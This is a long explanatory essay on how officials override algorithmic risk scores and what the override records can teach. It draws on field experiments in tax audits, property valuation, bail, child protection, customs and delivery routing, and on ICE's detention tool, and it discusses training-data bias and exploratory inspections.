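In an experiment at Senegal's tax administration, inspectors selected half of the year's audits of firms and a transparent risk-scoring formula selected the other half. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* that the formula's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors', detected 47% less evasion, and were less cost-effective. They also didn't reduce corruption, although the Belgian customs officers defended taking choices away from officials as a way to keep them honest.

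The size of the difference is uncertain because the estimate has changed a great deal. According to an abstract that Brockmeyer provided for a talk in April 2024, audits of the inspectors' cases were more likely to uncover evasion than audits of the formula's cases, but the two groups detected similar amounts. In the September 2025 version of their abstract, Bachas and colleagues estimated that the formula's cases detected 89% less evasion than the inspectors'. That is 11 francs for every 100 detected in the inspectors' cases, compared with 53 francs on the later estimate.

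The World Bank's replication files, Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues' *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (2026), also give 47%, so that is the current figure. The bank's verification report, Reyes Retana and Smith's *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (2026), confirms that the code reproduces every table and figure in the main text. Neither document explains why 89% became 47%, and reproducing the numbers does not show that the new method of calculation is better than the old one. The formula did not detect more evasion than the inspectors in any of these three versions, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

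The inspectors chose very different firms from the formula. *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas 2018), a set of slides from an early stage of the project, gives an average risk score of 95 for the formula's picks, 33 for the inspectors' picks and 25 for firms drawn at random. The audits suggest that the score was a poor guide to the evasion an audit could uncover. But an administration that had evaluated the inspectors by how often they agreed with the score would have concluded that they were bad at their jobs.

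Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale* that inspectors tended to choose larger firms, which may explain part of their advantage. A large firm that hides 10% of its tax owes the state more than a small one that hides the same share. A formula could also select firms by size, so this advantage doesn't necessarily require an inspector's judgement.

### What the software had to learn from

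A second experiment in Senegal produced the opposite result. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) reports on a property tax census of more than 41,600 properties in 94 Dakar neighbourhoods. (Sarr also worked on the audit experiment.) In half of the neighbourhoods, officials valued each property using their own judgement. In the other half, they recorded each property's features, and an algorithm combined these with satellite images to calculate a value. The researchers also calculated what a second algorithm would have done without any input from officials.

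Certified property assessors valued 2,289 of the properties independently. Their valuations didn't depend on which cases an official had chosen to look at, so the comparison avoids the selective labels problem.

| Method | Average error compared with officials' judgement | Tax rate on the most expensive fifth of properties |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgement | – | 1.7% |
| Algorithm using officials' entries | 45% lower | 5.2% |
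| Algorithm alone | 56% lower | 6.6% |

By law, the rate on the most expensive fifth of properties should have been 8.6%. Officials undervalued most properties and undervalued expensive ones the most, so owners of the cheapest fifth paid a higher rate (3.8%) than owners of the most expensive fifth.

The algorithm that worked alone was the most accurate, even though it fitted the assessors' valuations less well during development. The mixed method lost its advantage in the field because officials entered wrong property details. This is a warning about relying on hurried staff for data, but it isn't evidence against overrides, because officials supplied the facts for the calculation and the study did not test the effect of letting them correct an implausible result.

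The most important difference between the two Senegalese experiments is probably whether the software had examples of the right answer to learn from. The property algorithms had 4,916 valuations by professional assessors. The audit formula had no such examples because, as Knebelmann and colleagues point out, nobody could observe true tax evasion in advance. It was closer to a risk score based on international practice. Like the property algorithms, the restaurant algorithms had examples to learn from, in their case past violations.

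A better model might not have solved the audit formula's problems. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have increased detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

But the workers' skills differed as well as the data. Knebelmann and colleagues describe the tax inspectors as highly skilled, whereas the officials who valued properties knew little about the market. When the researchers showed these officials photographs of houses, the officials undervalued the expensive ones just as they did in the field. Nobody could bribe them in that test, which suggests ignorance rather than collusion. The two experiments therefore can't show how much the data and the skills each contributed.

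The property result also has a weakness, because the researchers used the assessors' valuations both to train the algorithms and to judge them. They reduced this problem by testing the algorithms on properties left out of the training. They also retrained the algorithms on values from their own surveys, and the algorithms still did better than the officials.

Customs falls somewhere between the two cases. An administration has records of many past infractions, but mostly from consignments that its old rules or its officers flagged for inspection. A model may therefore predict the usual frauds well but have very little data on new ones.

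### Knowledge that the software lacks

Even in Dakar, officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest fifth of properties, and they did relatively better when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing poor owners should let officials value the cheapest fifth and use the algorithm alone for the rest.

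It is hard to tell whether an override reflects useful knowledge or misplaced confidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines American judges who see an algorithm's recommendation, and may override it, when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Selective labels are also a problem here, because a court can learn whether a defendant would misbehave on release only by releasing him. The paper develops statistical methods to estimate the missing results.

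Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% made fairer and more accurate decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. There is some evidence that these judges did better because they were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to a striking event.

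An average would hide the difference between the best judges and the other 90%. A court that looked only at the average might abolish overrides and lose the best judges' contribution, while a court that kept overrides because of a few impressive examples would also keep the other judges' mistakes.

Differences between officials also mattered in Dakar, where they explained 34% of the variation in valuation errors. In the restaurant pilot, by contrast, nearly every inspector favoured her own list, so managers could not have solved the problem by identifying a few stubborn people.

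### Goals outside the score, and effort

Workers sometimes override a system to pursue a goal it doesn't measure. The restaurant algorithms, for example, did not factor in travel time. An evaluation that counts only violations would treat an override that saved an inspector an hour of driving as a mistake. Glaeser and colleagues were right to test several goals, though they could test only those they had data on. They mention deterrence and fairness as other possible goals, but the department had told them that its priority was finding the most dangerous restaurants.

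Workers may also pursue a goal that their organisation never approved. In the photograph experiment, officials valued the same property 31% lower when told that its owner had retired. Many people in Senegal regard pensioners as vulnerable, so the officials may have meant to be kind. But retired owners did not have cheaper properties or lower incomes than other owners, and the tax code did not authorise the discount. A government that wants to help pensioners can put the discount in the law, so that everyone who qualifies gets it.

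Effort is harder to separate from judgement, because the person who disagrees with a selection often has to carry it out. Suppose Senegal's inspectors carried out 80% of the audits they had selected and 63% of those the formula had selected. If audits that never happened count as finding nothing, the formula's half would yield 21% less even if its firms were equally promising. The actual rates may be different, but inspectors' reluctance to carry out the formula's audits could make its selections look worse than they were.

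There is some evidence of such reluctance. Inspectors carried out fewer of the formula's audits, and the firms' measurable characteristics could not explain why, according to Brockmeyer's abstract. The inspectors may have known something missing from the data, such as that a firm had closed. They may also have preferred their own cases. An inspector who doubts a case may search it less thoroughly, find nothing, and become more certain that the formula is useless.

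Researchers can reduce this problem by hiding who selected a case, as the Pakistani trial hides the original lane. But managers can't treat inspectors' effort only as a source of error, because a list won't deliver its predicted gains if inspectors won't work through it.

### Choosing cases and correcting a particular order

The restaurant and tax inspectors were choosing a few cases out of many, usually before visiting any of them. Software with good data has an advantage at this task because it can apply the same standard to thousands of cases. In the floor tiles example, by contrast, the system has already chosen the container, and the officer has to decide whether something she can see makes the order wrong.

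Workers who do poorly at the first task may still be good at the second. Staff at the Allegheny hotline responded to their tool as an organisation would want. Their decisions had generally moved closer to its assessments since its launch, but they departed from the score more often when a software fault had made it wrong, making what De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2022) call "corrective overrides".

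The bail study is a reason not to be too optimistic about corrections. Judges also rule on one defendant at a time, often with information that the algorithm lacks, and most of their overrides made things worse. Seeing a case firsthand helps only if the worker notices something relevant. For example, "factory seconds" printed on a carton of chipped tiles explains a low price. An importer's apparent nervousness, or last week's big seizure from a similar lorry, may make a much stronger impression on an officer but be much less informative.

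Two child-protection experiments support giving workers both a score and the freedom to disagree with it. In *Better Together?*, researchers gave teams access to a risk score for a random selection of 4,681 reported families. The teams could choose whether to use the score, and they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. The fall in children's injuries mentioned earlier occurred even though workers kept full control over which families to investigate.

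*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a score, more of the children at highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Little changed for children at lower risk, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

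These are good results for workers and the score combined, but both experiments compared the combination only with workers who had no score. Without a group in which the score alone decided, they can't show whether workers improved on the score when they disagreed with it. The restaurant pilot could at least address that question, because it recorded the inspectors' choices and the algorithms' choices separately. Few child-protection agencies would let a score decide by itself, and for good reason, but they could record each worker's view before showing the score and later compare the cases in which the two disagreed.

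A customs office should likewise measure waivers and added inspections separately, because a single figure for "overrides" would hide how well an officer does at each. Suppose random checks find irregularities in 3% of the consignments an officer waives, and the inspections she adds find something 2% of the time. At the costs given earlier, a waiver is worthwhile when the chance of an irregularity is below 5%, so her waivers are good. Her added inspections are poor, since even the weakest band of orders in Dakar found something 6.6% of the time. She should keep the power to waive, but the office would gain little from letting her choose containers.

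It takes time to learn how good one person's overrides are. Suppose the office opens 20 of an officer's waived containers and finds nothing wrong. If 5% of the containers she waives are irregular, the chance of that result is 36%. If 15% are irregular, the chance is 4%. Twenty clean containers are therefore reasonable evidence that she isn't careless, but the office can't use them to tell a good officer from an excellent one. An office that wants to give its best officers more freedom will need to collect results for months, or judge a whole team together. It also has to draw the 20 containers at random, because an officer who can choose which of her waivers are checked will choose the ones she is sure about.

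## Turning overrides and inspection results into training data

An office that opens a random sample of waived containers can also use the results to improve the software. The system selects a consignment, an officer inspects it or waives the inspection, and somebody records the outcome. Analysts then retrain the model on the new records before it makes the next selection. Retraining means changing the weights in a points system, or recalculating each importer's share of irregular declarations if the system uses frequencies, as Laporte did in Dakar.

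If this loop works, an officer who finds chipped tiles in one container can save her colleagues from searching the next ten. It often fails because the records reflect the office's habits as well as the goods.

### Where the loop breaks

Because of selective labels, an importer whom nobody inspects has no recorded infractions. His infraction frequency of zero lowers his score, so nobody inspects him the next year either.

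Waivers cause a less obvious problem. In the hypothetical office, officers waived 252 of 630 orders and found 133 irregular consignments among the rest. The analyst who retrains the model can leave the waived cases out of the data or enter them as clean. The table shows how often the orders would appear to be right under each choice, both for these officers and for officers who waive 252 orders at random and find only 84 irregular consignments.

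| | Careful officers | Officers who waive at random |
|---|---|---|
| True share irregular | 22% | 22% |
| Waived cases left out | 35% | 22% |
| Waived cases entered as clean | 21% | 13% |

Leaving waived containers out of the training data overstates the risk if the officers judge well, and entering them as clean understates it if the officers are careless. The remedy, as before, is to open a random sample of the waived containers. If the office opens one in ten, the analyst can count each result ten times.

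Completed inspections can mislead her too. Suppose officers carry out all 630 orders but search so hastily that they catch only half of the 140 irregular consignments. They will record 70 consignments as irregular and 560 as clean, but one in eight of those recorded as clean will be irregular.

The problem is worse when some officers are more hurried than others. Suppose two sheds each receive 315 inspection orders, 70 of them for irregular consignments. Officers in the quiet shed find 63 of the 70, and officers in the busy shed find 35. The records then show irregularities in 20% of the quiet shed's orders and 11% of the busy shed's. A model trained on these results would rate the busy shed's goods as safer and send fewer inspections there, even though smuggling is easier there.

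The reasons officers write down are also hard to use. "Seconds", "2nd quality" and "damaged, hence cheap" all mean the same thing, but a database counts them as three reasons. A language model could group such comments, though an analyst would have to check its work. It couldn't help with answers that have too little detail, which Belgian risk experts complain about. Reasons chosen from a fixed menu are easy to count, but officers at Houston recorded wrong reasons because the right one wasn't on the menu.

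### A record for one waived inspection

A usable record needs only about a dozen fields, and the software can fill in many of them. Here is a record for the floor tiles, using the points from the earlier example.

| Field | Entry | Who enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Container C-2041, physical inspection, 3 March, 10:20 | Software |
| Version of the rules | 12 | Software |
| Score and threshold | 55, threshold 50 | Software |
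| Rules that fired | Low declared value (30), port with recent drug seizures (25) | Software |
| Decision | Inspection waived | Officer |
| Rule disputed | Low declared value | Officer |
| Reason, from a menu | Condition of the goods explains the price | Officer |
| Fact observed | Chipped tiles, cartons marked "factory seconds", photo attached | Officer |
| Extent of search | Doors open, front row seen, 5 minutes | Officer |
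| Approval | Supervisor's name, 10:31 | Supervisor |
| Random follow-up | Chance 1 in 10, selected | Software |
| Outcome | Fully unpacked, no irregularity | Second officer |

A container's outcome should be listed as "unknown" until somebody has unpacked it, so that the analyst doesn't treat the tiles inside as clean. She also needs to know how likely the container was to be selected for inspection so that she can weight the result.

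The field for the disputed rule lets her test the objection. Without the 30 points for low value, the container would have scored 25, too low to trigger an inspection or a check of the papers. So if the officer is right about the price, the system should not have issued the order. The officer's evidence doesn't affect the 25 points for the port, though, and a glance at the front row wouldn't reveal drugs at the back. If follow-ups keep finding drugs behind honestly priced tiles, the inspections should not have been waived, even though the price rule may still be wrong.

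Officers should use the same form after an inspection that finds nothing. The analyst could then see why the price looked suspicious, and whether the officer unpacked the container or just looked through the door. The software should attach the record to the order automatically, since American auditors found completed examinations that nobody had linked to the shipment. If several officers choose "other" and describe the same reason, somebody should add it to the menu.

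### Inspecting some cases in order to learn

The office can't learn about consignments the system never selects from records of waivers, even good ones. It needs exploration, which means inspecting some consignments that the system doesn't rank highest in order to learn about them.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), a mathematical study of insurance claims, shows that always investigating the claims most likely to be fraudulent can lead to inconsistent learning, meaning that the model's estimates may never settle on the right values, however many claims people investigate. The study proposes choosing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. A claim with a 30% chance would then be 15 times as likely to be investigated as one with a 2% chance, but either could be chosen.

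In *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, Sundong Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020) tested a more elaborate method on customs declarations. (Sundong Kim was not involved in the restaurant study.) In active learning, an algorithm chooses the examples for which a human's answer would be most useful. Kim and colleagues used a model called DATE to estimate the chance of fraud and the extra revenue an inspection would raise. Each week, they assigned 90% of inspections to the declarations with the highest fraud scores and the other 10% to declarations chosen for what officers might learn from them.

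The method for choosing that 10%, which they call gATE, favours declarations that the model is unsure about. If s is the fraud score, from 0 to 1, the weight for uncertainty is

u = 1 − 1.8 × |s − 0.5|

A declaration scoring 0.5 has a weight of 1, while one scoring 0.9 has a weight of 0.28. A score of 0 or 1 still gives a weight of 0.1, in case the model is overconfident. gATE multiplies the weight by the logarithm of the expected revenue and combines the result with a measure of how much the declaration would change the model. It then picks a varied set of declarations so that officers don't inspect many similar shipments. If the model has performed badly on the last four weeks of data, gATE chooses at random instead. Random choices also make it harder for traders to work out what triggers an inspection.

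The data came from three African countries that had inspected nearly all their imports, so the researchers had a result for every declaration a strategy might select. They began each simulation with a month of data, cut the inspection rate in steps from 100% to 10%, and retrained the model every week only on the selected declarations. The table shows the extra revenue each strategy raised, as a percentage of what a perfect selection of the same size would have raised.

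| | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared imports | 0.42 million | 1.93 million | 4.17 million |
| Average share fraudulent | 1.6% | 4.1% | 8.2% |
| Likely frauds only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| 90% likely frauds, 10% random | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| 90% likely frauds, 10% gATE | 60.8% | 83.7% | 57.5% |
| Random only | 7.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |

In countries M and N, exploration did no harm and may have helped a little. In country T it helped enormously, because trade there changed during the five years of data. For one group of goods, a country that had supplied little became the main source within about two years. The model that chose only likely frauds kept selecting items from importers it already had data on. It selected 410,949 items from 1,392 importers, whereas exploration alone covered 8,744 importers with a tenth as many inspections.

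One importer in country T made 59 declarations in under three years, eight of them fraudulent, and the simulated system inspected none of them. An exploratory inspection then caught a fraud, and the retrained model caught his later ones. When the system inspected only the declarations it considered likely frauds, it never caught him.

The exploratory inspections improved the model so much that about 28% of all inspections under the mixed strategy found a fraud, compared with 12% when the system chose only likely frauds. Fewer than 6% of the exploratory inspections themselves found one, which is below the national average, because the most suspicious declarations had already gone to the other part of the strategy. An office that judged each inspection only by what it found would cancel the exploratory ones, even though they made the others more effective.

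These results come from a simulation on past declarations, in which officers carried out every inspection and traders couldn't react to the new strategy. The results also depend on the original inspections having been thorough, which is doubtful when a country tries to inspect everything. On a year of artificial data, Kim and colleagues found that the mixed strategy did slightly worse than choosing only likely frauds (29.2% against 30.3%). The best share of exploration was 1% in country M and 30% in country T, and an administration can't know in advance which of the two it resembles.

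There is still a good case for trying it. The researchers began this work because they had piloted DATE in live use and found that changes in trade could ruin its performance. Some of the same team, Park, Kim and Cha (2022), later tested a way for countries to share patterns of fraud in *Knowledge Sharing via Domain Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection*, again using past declarations that officers had fully inspected. Many customs offices already inspect a small random sample. Random exploration did about as well as gATE, and Kim and colleagues advise administrations to start with something simple.

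The hypothetical office could explore by reassigning the 63 lowest-scoring of its 630 inspections. It could use 25 of them to check one in ten waivers and the other 38 to check consignments that the system had let through. If the inspections it gave up were like the weakest band of orders in Dakar, it would lose only about four finds.

### Predicting what packers and drivers will do

A warehouse can also learn from overrides by predicting them. At Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that this increased packing time.

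The researchers distinguish two causes. Sometimes a packer has information the software lacks and has a better solution. Other times the instruction is too complicated, and she can't or doesn't want to follow it exactly. For example, a box may be big enough in theory but take several attempts to pack.

Their new algorithm predicted when packers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions for those packages beforehand. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm. According to a summary with the same title by Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), the trial involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages over two weeks in 2018. Among the packages the algorithm singled out, switching fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

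The gain is modest, but the evidence for it is strong because the assignment was random and packing time can be measured without judging who was right. The software did not have to determine whether each packer had a good reason. If an instruction is so awkward that workers keep abandoning it, the company can gain by issuing a different one, even if the original was better in theory. Larger boxes also use more material, so a company should weigh that cost against the time saved.

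Delivery drivers depart from their instructions far more often. Supply Chain Management Review's *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery* describes a study in which drivers deviated on nearly half of the routes in Mexico and four out of five in the United States. A model predicted the deviations with 71% accuracy in Mexico and 84% in the United States. Always predicting a deviation would be right about 80% of the time in the United States, so the model's 84% is only a small improvement.

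Some of these drivers have knowledge that the route planner lacks. Deutsche Post DHL's *Courier-oriented route optimization for last-mile delivery at Deutsche Post* mentions good parking spots, the best times to visit businesses, and which neighbours will take a parcel. The company found this knowledge almost impossible to collect directly, so it built an algorithm that infers it from past tours and introduced it across Germany. Amazon took a similar approach in a research competition it organised. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) explains that contestants received routes that experienced drivers had taken.

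Past routes contain the drivers' habits as well as their knowledge. Dieter, Caron and Schryen, in *Integrating driver behavior into last-mile delivery routing*, distinguish the two by assuming that a pattern shared by many drivers probably reflects knowledge, since personal preferences vary. Their software predicts the route a driver would choose, then looks for a cheaper one that differs from it by no more than a set amount.

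Evidence from Shanghai casts doubt on that assumption. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) used records of 1.4 million deliveries to calculate the fastest order of stops for 54,390 routes. Couriers' next stop matched the calculated one only 47% of the time. They strongly preferred nearby stops, even when a longer trip at that point would have shortened the whole route. The predicted travel times of their routes exceeded the optimum by a median of 54% and a mean of 91%, and the gap was larger for inexperienced couriers. If so many couriers share this preference, a model trained on their routes could learn it as though it were expertise.

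The couriers may never have seen the calculated routes, so their departures from those routes can't be counted as overrides. The comparison also favours the algorithm, which searches for the lowest predicted time and so will tend to pick journeys whose times the model has underestimated. Nobody drove the optimal routes to see how long they took. The true loss is probably smaller than 54%, but couriers would need a lot of private knowledge to make up for all of it. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) likewise uses Amazon's data to show that the routes drivers prefer are not necessarily the cheapest.

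### How officers' dissent changed a detention tool

A poor route wastes an afternoon, but people's liberty was at stake when an American immigration enforcement agency adapted its software to its officers' overrides.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced a risk tool in 2012 that recommended whether to detain or release each person. The Obama administration hoped it would make detention decisions more consistent and less harsh. Officers and supervisors could dissent if they explained why in writing, and supervisors could decide against the recommendation. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) covers 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, during which ICE used 19 versions of the tool.

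Officers objected mainly to the tool's leniency. With a 2012 version, they disagreed with the tool in 33% of the cases it rated as a low security risk and 18% of those it rated as high. In January 2014, ICE headquarters told field offices that it was changing the scoring, partly so that supervisors would override it less often. The new scoring gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low-risk rating.

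Another revision in February 2015 dropped most of the factors that measured a person's ties to home and community. In effect, it ruled out release for several groups, many of whom were clearly no security risk, according to Koulish and Calvo. Officers' dissent was only one cause, as the government had also just announced new enforcement priorities. One change was lenient, in that minor traffic offences no longer added to the security score. This looks like a real correction, because some states didn't issue driving licences to people without immigration papers, so a conviction for driving without a licence is weak evidence that somebody is dangerous.

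Dissent fell over the years, but that alone doesn't show that the revisions succeeded, because ICE could get the same result by copying its officers' decisions, right or wrong. By the last version in the study, officers objected to under 2% of high-risk ratings but still wanted a harsher rating in 20% of low-risk cases.

Koulish and Calvo attribute part of that gap to a punitive bias, which they measure as the part their statistical model can't explain. Officers may have known facts about a person that were missing from the data, which weakens this evidence. Their evidence from timing is stronger. On Monday 26 September 2016, the officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers dissented in an average of 26% of low-risk cases around that time, but in 43.5% on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday. The scoring hadn't changed, and the people in custody are unlikely to have become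 so much more dangerous in two days. Retraining the tool on that week's decisions would have built a reaction to political news into the scores.

People at ICE made these changes by hand and announced them in memos. A model automatically retrained every week on officers' decisions could drift in the same direction without anyone announcing the change.

Both ICE and Alibaba changed their software to match what workers did, but Alibaba also measured packing time. The equivalent for ICE would be measuring whether people it released came to their hearings and obeyed the law. When an officer overrides the software to detain someone, ICE can't learn what that person would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem again.

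### Telling a correction from a preference, a bias or a shortcut

Suppose officers keep waiving inspections of cheap floor tiles. Before anyone changes the price rule, the office should find out why.

| Why officers waive | What the records would show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Correction: damaged tiles really are cheap | Random follow-ups rarely find anything, and officers still inspect cheap tiles in good condition | The price rule |
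| Preference: officers consider small tax frauds unimportant | Follow-ups find undervalued tiles, which doesn't surprise the officers | Nothing until managers decide how much such frauds matter |
| Bias: officers trust local firms | They waive orders for local firms and inspect identical loads from foreign ones | How the office reviews waivers |
| Shortcut: officers want to finish on time | Waivers increase late in the shift or at distant sheds | The schedule or the staffing |

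The random follow-ups matter most because they show whether the waivers are right, whatever the officer's motive. An officer who wants to go home early may still be right about the tiles. The other patterns help when there are too few follow-ups to tell whether the waivers are right.

To test for a shortcut, the office can compare how often officers waive similar orders at different times of day. If they waive 40% in the morning and 60% in the last hour, the goods probably don't explain the difference. Inspections that officers carry out need the same check. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite research by Ibanez and Toffel in which food-safety inspectors reported fewer violations at the end of the working day. Testing for bias is harder, but a second officer could judge the photographs and papers without seeing the importer's name.

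Officers may be right that the administration spends too much time on small tax frauds, but as with the pensioners' discount in Dakar, the decision isn't theirs. If analysts quietly retrain the model on officers' waivers, they change the policy without anyone having decided to.

It is therefore safer to train the model on what inspections find than on what officers choose. Overrides are still useful because they show where to look. If ten officers dispute the same rule, the office can direct some of its exploratory inspections to the containers those officers waived. If the containers are clean, analysts can draft a new rule and try it on a random half of the orders, as Alibaba did with its packing instructions.

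A valid correction can become wrong once smugglers start printing "factory seconds" on their own cartons, so the office should keep opening a few loads with that label at random after the rule has changed.

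## Drawing out what workers know and building it into the system

A waiver form records what an officer can put into words while a lorry waits. Much of what she knows never goes on a form, because nobody asks about it or because she no longer notices it. What workers know from practice but have not written down is called tacit knowledge.

Imagine an office that X-rays containers of onions. Software checks the images for empty spaces where smugglers could hide goods, and adds 35 points to a load's score if it finds one. Loads from one port nearly always have a narrow channel running from the doors to the back wall. An officer who has opened dozens of them knows that the packers leave it so that air can reach the onions. Other rules add 20 points, which brings these loads to 55, above the threshold of 50, so she keeps receiving orders to unpack them.

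### What an interview leaves out

If a developer asks her how she recognises a suspicious load, she will probably talk about seals, paperwork and unfamiliar importers. She is unlikely to mention the channel, because she sees it as a normal part of how onions look.

People also tend to describe the official procedure instead of what they do. Researchers who study work call these "work as imagined" and "work as done". *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021) compares the two at a Canadian plant that overhauls aircraft engines. The plant's manuals set limits for each type of damage on each area of a part. Inspectors also consider whether a repair they have already ordered will remove a new defect, because a second repair would then wear away more metal for no benefit.

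Cabour and colleagues cite an estimate that up to half of the knowledge inspectors use is tacit. That fraction is hard to interpret, but the manuals clearly leave out a good deal.

Workers may also have reasons to keep quiet. Some fear they are helping to build their replacement. Others may not want to tell an employer about their shortcuts. The engine inspectors, for example, sometimes rub out a small defect with sandpaper, which saves them from sending the part to a slow and expensive review board.

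Interviews are still the right place to start, because they are cheap and give an outsider the general picture. The engine researchers used them for that, and used other methods to learn what the inspectors did without thinking.

### From watching the work to trying a prototype

The simplest of these methods is to watch. A researcher follows the officer for a few shifts without interrupting and notes the time, what the officer looks at and touches, and whom she asks. This shows what she does but not why, so on later shifts the researcher asks her to think aloud. Cabour and colleagues asked inspectors what they were trying to do, how they had reached a decision and whether they could have done something else.

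In their log of one inspection, the inspector stops scanning the part at 7:16 and touches a particular spot. Two minutes later the inspector reports an impact with a sharp edge, probably a nick, and then confirms it with a magnifying glass. An engineer designing a camera system would want to know that the inspector relied partly on touch.

Talking can disrupt the work, and some habits are too quick to describe. The researchers therefore went back to inspectors with notes or recordings of their own work and asked them to comment on particular moments.

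In the onion example, an observer sees the officer open the doors and shine a torch along the gap to the back wall. When the observer asks why she ignored the gap itself, the officer says that loads from that port always have a channel. The developer now has a possible rule, but doesn't yet know what she was looking for at the back.

Reconstructing a hard past case can answer that. The researcher brings the old declaration and X-ray image, and the officer goes through the case in order, explaining what she saw first, what she expected, and what changed her mind. The researcher keeps stopping her to ask what a new colleague would have done at that point. The officer remembers a load in which the channel ended a metre short of the back wall, with cigarettes behind the last row of sacks. So the channel is reassuring only if it runs the full length of the container.

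This method is less reliable than observation because it depends on memory. People remember their successes better than the loads they wrongly released, and knowing how a case ended makes the clues seem more obvious than they were. The old documents help because they show what the officer could have known at the time.

Next, the researcher gives several officers the same 40 images from real cases. Each officer sorts them alone into loads to open and loads to release, and explains each choice aloud. The researcher can also hide a detail to see whether it affects their choices. If officers start opening channel loads when the port's name is hidden, they were relying on the port.

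Cabour and colleagues did something similar with engine parts. Two experienced inspectors first measured and judged every defect on four fan blades and a turbine shaft. Three experienced inspectors then examined the blades while thinking aloud, though only one person examined the shaft. The researchers sometimes withheld information to see how an inspector would manage without it.

Sorting also shows how far officers agree, but the raw figure can mislead. Suppose two officers make the same choice on 34 of the 40 images, or 85%. If each releases 80% of the loads, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

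kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. These officers are only about halfway between the two, so it is too early to turn either one's judgement into a rule.

The last method is to try out a design. The developer can start with a mock-up, such as a paper sketch of the screen showing a real order, and ask the officer what she would do next. A working prototype can then run during normal shifts, showing what the new rules would have ordered while the old orders still apply. These trials help developers discover what nobody thought to mention. In the onion example, the new exception almost never takes effect because the declaration names the port where the container last changed ships, whereas the officer learns where the onions came from by reading the sacks.

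### Which part of the system to change

A developer who hears that the channel is normal will probably write an exception, but what the officer knows about onions could change seven parts of the system.

| What the officer knows | Part to change | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Odd packing breaks no law, but undeclared goods do | Definition of a violation | Stop counting "irregular packing" as an infraction |
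| New colleagues used to record channel loads as irregular | Labels | Correct those records before retraining |
| The sacks name the port of packing | Input data | Add that port to the record |
| An innocent channel reaches the back wall | Exception rule | Remove the 35 points for a full-length channel from this port |
| Unpacking onions takes 150 minutes | Threshold | Require a higher chance of an irregularity |
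| The same fact | Time allotted | Schedule 150 minutes instead of 60 |
| "Abnormal density" doesn't tell her where to look | Explanation shown | Mark the gap on the image and give its length |

The order of these changes matters. If the old records count channel loads as infractions, a model that uses frequencies will rate the port itself as risky. An exception would remove the points for the gap, but the port would still raise the score of every load that comes through it, whether or not the load is onions. Correcting the labels first might make the exception unnecessary.

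If a missed irregularity is still counted as a loss of 1,200 minutes, unpacking onions is worthwhile only when the chance of an irregularity is above 150/1,200, or 12.5%, instead of 5%. Even an officer who has only complained that onions "take forever" has pointed the developers to a number they need, the time it takes to unpack them.

Changing the definition of a violation is a bigger step than the others because it changes what the office is looking for. The officer can point out the problem, but she and a developer shouldn't settle it by themselves. Participatory design, in which the people who will work with a system help design it and influence decisions, is partly about who makes such choices.

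The right explanation depends on how the worker needs to use it. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces and asked them to demonstrate the software they used. Doctors made the final decision themselves and needed explanations that helped them check the software's suggestions. Bank staff had to tell customers what the software had decided about their loans, so they needed reasons they could pass on. Workers whose tasks the software directed needed to see its patterns over time and be able to dispute them.

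Each group came from a different line of work, so some of these differences may reflect the job more than the software's role. A customs officer may need all three kinds of explanation. She has to know where to look in the container and what to tell the trader whose onions she is delaying, and it would help her to know how often the rule has been wrong about this port.

### What engineers learned from engine inspectors

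The engine study was part of a project to automate the inspection of three of the more than a thousand types of part at the plant. Cabour and colleagues held 59 sessions, totaling about 58 hours, with inspectors and the people around them, and studied the manuals separately. They also interviewed the engineers designing the machine to find out what the engineers needed to know.

The engineers admitted to a lot of guesswork. One said the manual had no criteria for some classes of defect and asked which limit inspectors applied, adding, "If we have this information, we'll code it." Another said the machine's images sometimes didn't show defects on edges and asked how inspectors found them.

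The fieldwork showed, for example, how inspectors tell a nick from a dent. The two can look alike when they are the same size, but the manual may allow a repair for one and not for the other. A nick pushes up the metal around its edge, and inspectors feel for this with a finger or a stylus. In the table's terms, this is knowledge about labels, and it also reveals a gap in the input data if the machine can't measure the raised edge.

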